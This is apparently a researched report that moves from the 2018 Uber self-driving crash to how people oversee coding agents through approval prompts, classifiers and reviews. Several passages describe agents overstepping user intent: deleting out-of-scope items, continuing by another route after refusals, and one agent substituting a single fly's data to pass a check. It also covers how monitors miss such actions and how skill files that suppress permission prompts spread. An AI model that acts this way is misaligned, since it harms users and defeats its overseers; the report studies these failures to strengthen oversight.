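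Uber trained its drivers to look out for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on the road. So the company was relying on the driver to handle a hazard that it knew about but had not designed its software to predict.

### Where Vasquez was looking

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes that night, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds.

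Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she hadn't. Green reports a later account in which she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages on a second phone. Neither phone was in the camera's view, so the video doesn't show which one she was looking at. If the later account is true, Uber bears more of the responsibility for distracting her, though she still wasn't watching the road.

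The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her personal phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB's finding of probable cause does not assign legal fault.

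### Would an attentive driver have had time?

Investigators found that the road was much brighter at that hour than it looks in the dashcam video. The video makes the crash look almost unavoidable, because Herzberg appears out of the dark only about 2 seconds before the impact. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The test doesn't show when an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg, because the officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew what to look for.

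The NTSB made a more cautious assumption. The car was leaving a curve when its sensors first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve tend not to look beyond their own lane, so the calculation starts when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the impact. A full stop took about 2.1 seconds, and the NTSB calculated that the driver had to start braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight. Those 1.9 seconds are the time available in the inequality from the start of this report, and the signal delay is zero because the driver was in the car.

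| Seconds after reaching the straight | Attentive driver | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 0.7 (assumed) | At least 2.9, since she was looking down |
| Time to understand and act | 0.8 (assumed) | About 1.0, until she steered |
| Total | 1.5 | About 3.9 |
| Time available | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| In time? | Yes, by 0.4 | No, by 2.0 |

The result for Vasquez holds for any reaction time, because she was still looking down when the deadline passed. The result for the attentive driver, however, depends on the assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Green argues that people react more slowly when supervising a self-driving car than when driving an ordinary one, and a supervisor who took 2.5 seconds would have missed the deadline.

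However, the NTSB's deadline is too strict. The NTSB subtracted the stopping time from the time to impact, but a car covers less ground each second as it brakes. Braking from 44.8 miles an hour at the rate police measured on that road, the car would have stopped in about 73 feet. That left 170 feet, or about 2.6 seconds, before the driver had to brake, if the brakes reached full force at once. So even the slower supervisor might just have stopped in time. Braking a little too late would still have made the impact less severe and given Herzberg more time to get clear.

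### The prosecution

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the local prosecutor's office in Maricopa County had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County.

In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver should have been able to see, because the video was probably misleading. By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona (Fortune, 2019).

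Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that street safety advocates objected to holding only her accountable, and not also her employer, the carmaker or the road's designers. The central reservation had what looked like a brick path leading to where Herzberg crossed, alongside signs against crossing. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15 reports that the original charge carried at least a year in prison, and that under the plea deal the conviction could become a misdemeanor after probation.

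### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation, even when that person had little control over what the system did.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of a critical water level, and the indirect reading was wrong. Operators aren't always blamed. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the manufacturer's responsibility was already clear by the time the story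 became public. In Tempe, by contrast, television stations aired video of the driver's face within days of the crash.

Elish asks whether a person should have had the safety driver's job at all, given how badly people take over from automation at the last moment. It is a good question, but Vasquez fits the definition of a moral crumple zone less well than the operators at Three Mile Island. She had a clear view, a working brake pedal and probably enough time. She had also completed three weeks of training, which covered the phone ban, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch video. Her case also differs from vigilance experiments, in which participants miss signals while trying to detect them, because she was streaming a television show. Elish relied on the NTSB's preliminary findings, which came out when it was less clear what Vasquez had been doing.

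The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and it gave the probable cause of the crash as the driver's failure to monitor. Green thinks these findings contradict each other, but they are compatible, because a predictable lapse can still be avoidable. The driver, Vasquez, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which helps explain why she stopped watching, but she could have left her phone in her bag.

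The same reasoning counts against Uber. If the lapse was predictable, the company should have planned for it, and only the company could put a second person back in the car, check the videos or keep Volvo's automatic braking on. Vasquez neglected a clear duty, so her conviction isn't simply misplaced blame. Elish's concept better describes how the blame was divided, since Vasquez was prosecuted but the people who had made her the last protection were not. Without Polk's reasons, we can't tell whether the evidence against Uber was weak or the law made a company hard to charge.

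When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

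## Approval prompts in coding agents

The safety driver in Tempe had to watch the road for a rare moment when she would need to intervene. Many coding agents instead stop before an action and show the user a request, called an approval prompt. This design meets two of the four conditions for useful control. The user has as long as they like to decide, because nothing happens until they answer, and refusing reliably stops the command. The prompt can still fail if the user doesn't notice that a command is dangerous or doesn't understand why. In a large experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, only about one person in seven refused a clearly dangerous command.

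### From proposed command to execution

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. A request goes through five steps:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a command to delete a folder. At this point the command is only text.
2. The surrounding software holds the command and compares it with the user's permission rules.
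3. If no rule settles the matter, the software displays the command. The user allows it, refuses it, or tells the software not to ask about similar commands again.
4. If the user allows the command, the software runs it.
5. The software returns the result, or the refusal, to the model, which selects its next action.

Because of the last step, refusing a command doesn't necessarily end the attempt. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to try another route, but "no" can mean either "not that way" or "don't do this at all". Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users a separate way to say each.

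The prompt also leaves out facts the user needs, such as whether a folder the agent would delete has a backup. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether and how the user can undo an action.

### Rules, classifiers and no checks

Answering every prompt is tedious, so coding agents offer alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who decides about each command | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
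| Ask every time | The user | The user stops reading |
| Allow-list | A rule the user wrote earlier | The rule covers more than the user meant |
| Automated classifier | A second AI model, and the user only after repeated blocks | The model misjudges the danger, or what the user wanted |
| No checks | Nobody | Mistakes take effect at once |

Users can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area from which commands can't reach anything valuable. This limits the damage a command can do, no matter who decides whether to run it, but someone has to configure access to each new resource the agent needs.

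An allow-list works well for a narrow command, such as one that formats code, but badly for one that starts Python, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to a classifier was no check at all rather than careful reading of each prompt.

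People who write permission rules in advance often put off the decision by choosing to be asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group answered every request, and another answered only those that a model had flagged. A third group wrote its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and private information, and chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules.

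The rule-writers blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the people who answered every request and 54% for those who had a model's help. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, and the difference from the model-assisted group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that rule-writers mostly chose "ask" is clearer, and it means they still had to make most decisions when prompted, when they were tired.

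Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and tried five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could neither inspect nor adjust much. Setting labels could also mislead. Under the setting "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, apparently because it had inferred permission from the user's request. An email draft is fairly harmless, but a user who trusts that label may wrongly think the agent will always ask before it acts.

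### How the classifier decides

Claude Code's classifier is part of a setting called auto mode, which was optional at first. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans in August 2026. In later releases it is the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). New users may therefore rarely see an approval prompt.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version, which sorted proposed actions into three groups:

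- Actions that only read or search ran immediately, as did anything covered by the user's narrow allow rules. Auto mode suspended broad rules, such as those for Python.
- Edits to files inside the project also ran immediately. The reasoning was that users could review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of files.
- The classifier judged everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

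The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that outputs only "block" or "allow" and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, it stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reasons through whatever the filter has stopped, which cut the share of harmless actions stopped to 0.4%.

The second stage also released some dangerous actions. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%, or about 9 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

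In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) might not mean that it may overwrite the project's history. Consent is hard for any outside reviewer to judge, because only the user knows what they meant.

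The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken one can't influence the decision, as it might influence a person's. The classifier can't check what a folder contains before the agent deletes it, but it would probably block the deletion if the user had only asked the agent to fix a failing test.

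The code editor Cursor has a classifier that can open files before deciding whether to block an action, since a command that runs a script is only as safe as the script. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. These figures show that the classifier is convenient, but not that it is safe, because they don't include how many dangerous actions it misses.

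When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user. The user is therefore on the loop most of the time and steps in only when the agent is already stuck, which makes it difficult to take over.

### One dangerous prompt per session

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

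The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked it in 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
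| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed, or about 5%. That is well below their average, so these commands seem to have been hard for people to catch too. Having people check every command as well as the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but it began from a much lower detection rate than in Mackworth's experiment, where people knew what they were looking for. Some of the decline may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

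The 13.6% is probably too low for a developer working on something that matters to them. The testers had no project of their own to lose. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. (What people say about their own care is generous evidence, of course.)

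Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the same article that announced the product as the default. The article gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% figure comes from an earlier version and different data. Still, these limitations are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

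Yan's participants did much better than the testers, which suggests that the setting matters a lot. The participants faced only 18 actions, seven of which were out of scope, so bad requests were common. Each request also described the action in plain language, while a developer has to work out what a command will do. Some of the participants' approvals may not have been mistakes. The unrequested action they allowed most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of those who answered every request approved.

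In the same experiment, the classifier flagged all seven unrequested actions and asked participants to decide, and they approved 46% of the approval requests. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this by blocking first and asking later, but it will sometimes block something the user wanted.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response by the independent developer Willison (2026), accepts that a classifier is better than constant approval prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to live systems.

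### Approvals and harm in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts (an earlier figure was 93%). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone is not enough evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if one in 100 were dangerous.

Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no when they have something to think about. Even this comparison is imperfect, because people can reject a safe plan that isn't what they want, but it suggests that users give more thought to a whole plan than to a single command.

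In Salerno and colleagues' survey of developers, 47.7% of those who answered the questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals. Someone who clicks "allow" 40 times may only be tired or in a hurry, and software that treats those clicks as a preference would make the carelessness permanent.

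Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more out of 10 for severity, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A score of 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

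This is closer to what users care about than a test with a planted command, but both percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (both numbers are invented), 10,000 manual sessions would include 6.3 seriously harmful ones and 10,000 auto mode sessions would include 7.2, reversing the order. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The result is encouraging for auto mode, but it doesn't show that switching a given user to it would prevent harm.

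### A harder test of an earlier version

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues, from two universities, published *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with much worse results. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contained 128 requests that were clear in purpose but often vague about their limits. The agent had to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people had jobs with similar names. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

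The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%. In 51 cases, this was because auto mode didn't check edits to files inside the project. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing an item, it deleted the entry from the file that listed the items. It was using another tool that worked, not trying to evade the classifier.

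Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

| Test | Unsafe actions missed |
|---|---|
| Invented data leaks (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to paid testers, newer version (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Real cases of overreach (Anthropic) | 17% |
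| AmPermBench, actions the classifier judged (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% |

The 17% and 81.0% figures are compatible because Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately put permitted and forbidden items next to each other. AmPermBench's tasks were artificial, and the agent attempted each one only once. Another AI model judged the actions, though a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, so the figures may not describe the current version.

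Together, the tests suggest that the classifier is good at catching commands that look dangerous but often misses ordinary commands aimed at the wrong thing. AmPermBench did not compare the classifier with human reviewers. The user who wrote "my stale job" would know which job they meant, so a person who actually reads the prompt may be better than the classifier at catching this kind of mistake.

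### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Users can also watch an agent work and interrupt it. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how often users approve actions automatically and how often they interrupt. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 past sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, according to The Greek Courier's copy of Anthropic's report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

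Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, so they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. If Anthropic is right, experienced users are still overseeing the agent, perhaps more efficiently.

The less comfortable reading is that these users have stopped overseeing most of what the agent does. They leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those they should have interrupted. People also interrupt because they have changed their minds or the agent is slow. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because users discovered the setting.

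Both descriptions probably fit some users. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, which allowed more than one answer, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while they worked, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. We would need data on whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments, which counts of interruptions don't provide.

Interrupting an agent also protects against fewer kinds of mistake than approving each action does. If an agent spends 20 minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, a user who checks after 5 minutes can stop it and save most of that time. But a command that deletes a folder may finish in less than a second, before anyone could read it. An experienced user who has given up approval prompts therefore needs another safeguard, such as a classifier, a sandbox or a backup, against fast, irreversible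 actions.

### When more requests make the reviewer worse

If reviewers tire, sending them every action may be less safe than sending them some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance that they stop a dangerous action, depends on how many requests they have already reviewed:

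**reliability = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))**

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can handle before they start to tire. Each request beyond C reduces reliability by s, which Turan sets at 0.02, down to a minimum, r_min, of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 100% reliable for the first 25 requests, 60% reliable at the 45th, and 20% reliable from the 65th onward.

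Turan ran this on 125 actions of the kind coding agents propose. For a capacity of 25, the results were:

| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| 64% (the safest setting) | 42% |
| 100% | 57% |

Sending the reviewer fewer than 64% of requests lets more harmful ones through because the guard misses them, and sending more has the same effect because the reviewer gets tired. This fatigue would also help an attacker, since a reviewer who has just approved many harmless requests is more likely to approve a harmful one.

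Turan simulated the reviewer instead of testing real people, and states that the result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way and that the shape matters more than the exact percentages. Turan also labelled the actions, two-thirds of which counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The simulated reviewer never recovers, although Mackworth found that half an hour's rest prevented the decline.

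Anthropic's experiment supports part of the assumption, because the testers got worse as they saw more prompts. But they started at about 17%, whereas Turan's reviewer starts at 100%. If real users are anywhere near as inattentive as those testers, adjusting the number of requests alone will not help much, because even a fresh reviewer would miss most of the dangerous ones.

People may read requests more carefully when a larger share of them are worth reading, which would be another reason to send fewer. The formula leaves this out because it makes reliability depend only on how many requests have arrived. In the survey, 63.6% said they looked harder at unexpected requests, and Yan's participants, who saw many questionable actions in a short session, refused far more of them than Anthropic's testers did. The two experiments differed in too many ways to prove the effect, but a study that varied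 only the share of dangerous requests could test it.

### Instructions not to ask

A user can approve or refuse an action only if the agent asks. Many agents load "skills", reusable files of instructions for particular jobs, which developers copy from each other. Some contain instructions to proceed without confirmation, skip a safety check or keep going until the job is finished.

In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public code repositories. They estimate that roughly 88,000 of them, about one in seventeen, contain an instruction that loosens human oversight. In the sample they labelled by hand, 70.1% of these instructions applied unconditionally, not just in special settings such as automated tests. The most common kind told the agent to add an option that suppresses permission questions, such as one that answers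 "yes" to everything.

Most people who wrote instructions that loosen oversight probably just wanted a job to run without stopping, and instructions that tighten it were more than twice as common in the sample. But the loosening instructions tend to appear where they could do more damage. Among skills with the same amount of language about oversight, those that ran shell code, installed packages or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing one. Copying also spreads these instructions widely, since 2.4% of the skill families that contain them accounted for half of all the copies. Sanko and Tian counted instructions and did not test how often agents follow them.

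If the software enforces an approval prompt, a sentence in a skill can't switch it off, though it may lead the agent to use a command that skips some other check. Claude Code also ignores a project's own settings file if the file would start the user in auto mode or without permission checks. But if the agent asks for approval only because it was instructed to, another instruction can override that. A user who wants to approve every deletion should therefore put that rule in the permission settings rather than rely on an instruction to the agent.

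## Checking work that an agent has finished

A user who gives up approval prompts can still check the agent's work at the end. For most code this is early enough, because a developer can take their time and reject a proposed change before it reaches a live system. It is too late if the agent has already bought tickets or sent a message. Mistakes are also hard to find in work that looks complete, and people often miss one while feeling sure that they haven't.

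### Defects that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. Of the agent's three solutions in each round, one was correct, one had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and one had a silent defect, which the checks missed. Participants couldn't submit their work until the checks passed, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

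One program had to calculate each member's bill by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancellations, but the agent's version ignored refunds too. A test with a cancelled charge would not have revealed the error. A test with a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would have, because the program would have given a balance of $50 instead of zero.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Nine of 12 people fixed the refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes, so a different set of defects could easily have produced a very different average.

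| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| They made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| They tested a sensible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| They recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| They fixed it | 28 |

Most of the people who missed a defect had therefore done some checking of their own. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the person rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

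Typing activity was also a poor guide to whether people would fix the defect. In the tasks where they fixed it, they spent 62% of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% in the tasks where they didn't. Successful tasks also took longer, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, but some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect after finding it.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since the second group had only six people. Some of the difference is probably chance, because participants fixed 39% of the silent defects they met before the visible failure. If the failure had made people alert and the alertness had then worn off,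 the rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

Agents usually leave a trace, a record of their plan and actions that sometimes includes screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use the traces of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

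In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, the log recorded three items in a shopping basket that held two, and the participant believed the log.

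The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished job: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' written explanations are more informative than these percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process seemed reasonable.

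The aquarium example shows how this goes wrong. Looking up the prices, multiplying by the number of visits and comparing the totals is a good plan even if one of the prices is a guess. A summary that lists "find the child's price" as a completed step hides the guess. A reviewer who compares the steps with what they would have done learns that the plan was sound, and easily takes this as evidence that the answer is right. Checking the plan catches errors that come from a bad plan, but misses those that come from carrying out a good plan badly.

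Reading the whole trace would avoid this, but it is slow. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read the log for this one trivia question.

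### Better displays

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement brought up the relevant screenshot or text. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
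| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. So the new display helped people find errors faster without helping them find more.

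The rise in confidence rests on those 11 cases per display, so its size is very uncertain, but it has a plausible explanation. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. The tick looked like the result of an inspection but only repeated the agent's claim.

Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

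The list of assumptions still seems worth keeping. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation. A reviewer can't tell whether such an answer is right without knowing which day the agent assumed.

Another approach is to help the reviewer understand the project instead of the agent's steps. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a map of a program's main parts and their connections, which updates as the agent changes the code. Sixteen developers each asked the agent for three features, each feature building on the last. Eight used the map alongside a chat window, and eight had only the chat.

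The developers with the map kept up their pace, while the chat group, which had no map, took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first. Each group earned 44 points on a test of how the new features worked, but 37 of the map group's points were for knowing how parts of the program relate, compared with 27 of the chat group's. The chat group earned more for knowing where particular code was. A developer can search for a location, so the map group's knowledge was probably more useful. The map group also trusted the agent slightly less than the chat group did, whereas Magentic-UI's new display had made people more confident.

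The experiment couldn't show whether the map helps anyone catch a mistake, because all 48 attempts passed their tests, and all eight map users admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. The median scores were also low, at 6 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without, even though participants were scored on features they had just had built and still had the project open.

### Reviewing at work

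Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the authors also worked. The developers described four kinds of oversight work:

- They restrict the agent before giving it a task, for instance with a list of things it must never delete.
- They draw up a plan with the agent and divide large jobs into pieces that they can test separately.
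- They watch the agent work and stop it if necessary, though most rarely did.
- They review and correct the result.

These developers mostly gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly, which may be why they seldom watched them work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now work for much longer at a time, so the finding may be out of date.

The developers talked about reviewing more than any other work, and they had found shortcuts for it. They judged the agent by its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Another gave two agents the same request and felt safer if they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents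 don't make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations. They have a point, since a developer who asks the agent to fix one thing may have to review all the code again in case something else changed. Shortcuts also do little harm in a prototype that nobody will rely on. But Dissanayake's participants used some of the same shortcuts, and they couldn't tell from their own confidence when the shortcuts had failed.

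Checking the result alone can fail too. Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory whose staff were testing agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The staff discovered the substitution only when they went through the agent's steps.

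In another task, the agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or moving. Python starts counting at zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, starts at one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame. The lead researcher could quickly check for larger errors by plotting the left and right legs to see whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks, but the plot would look almost the same with the labels one frame off.

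The plan in the aquarium answer was sensible, but a reviewer also needed to check the numbers. In the fly task, the numbers were fine but the method was wrong. Someone has to know the subject well enough to tell whether to worry about the numbers or the method.

### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that overseers lose this kind of knowledge. The paper describes this loss of skill as "oversight degrades the overseer", and Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators. As their skill fades, people who use agents approve more while examining less. If developers train later models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are quick to skim.

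The evidence the paper cites is suggestive but indirect. A study at several medical centres reported signs of lost skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies after exposure to AI. This study is the most relevant because it looked at professionals doing their real job. But it was observational, so something else might have changed in the same period, and spotting abnormalities in a colonoscopy is quite different from supervising an agent. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That might mean only that the task took less effort, and it doesn't show that they became worse at judging essays. The paper also relies on self-reports. Dissanayake and colleagues heard a similar one from a student they interviewed, who felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

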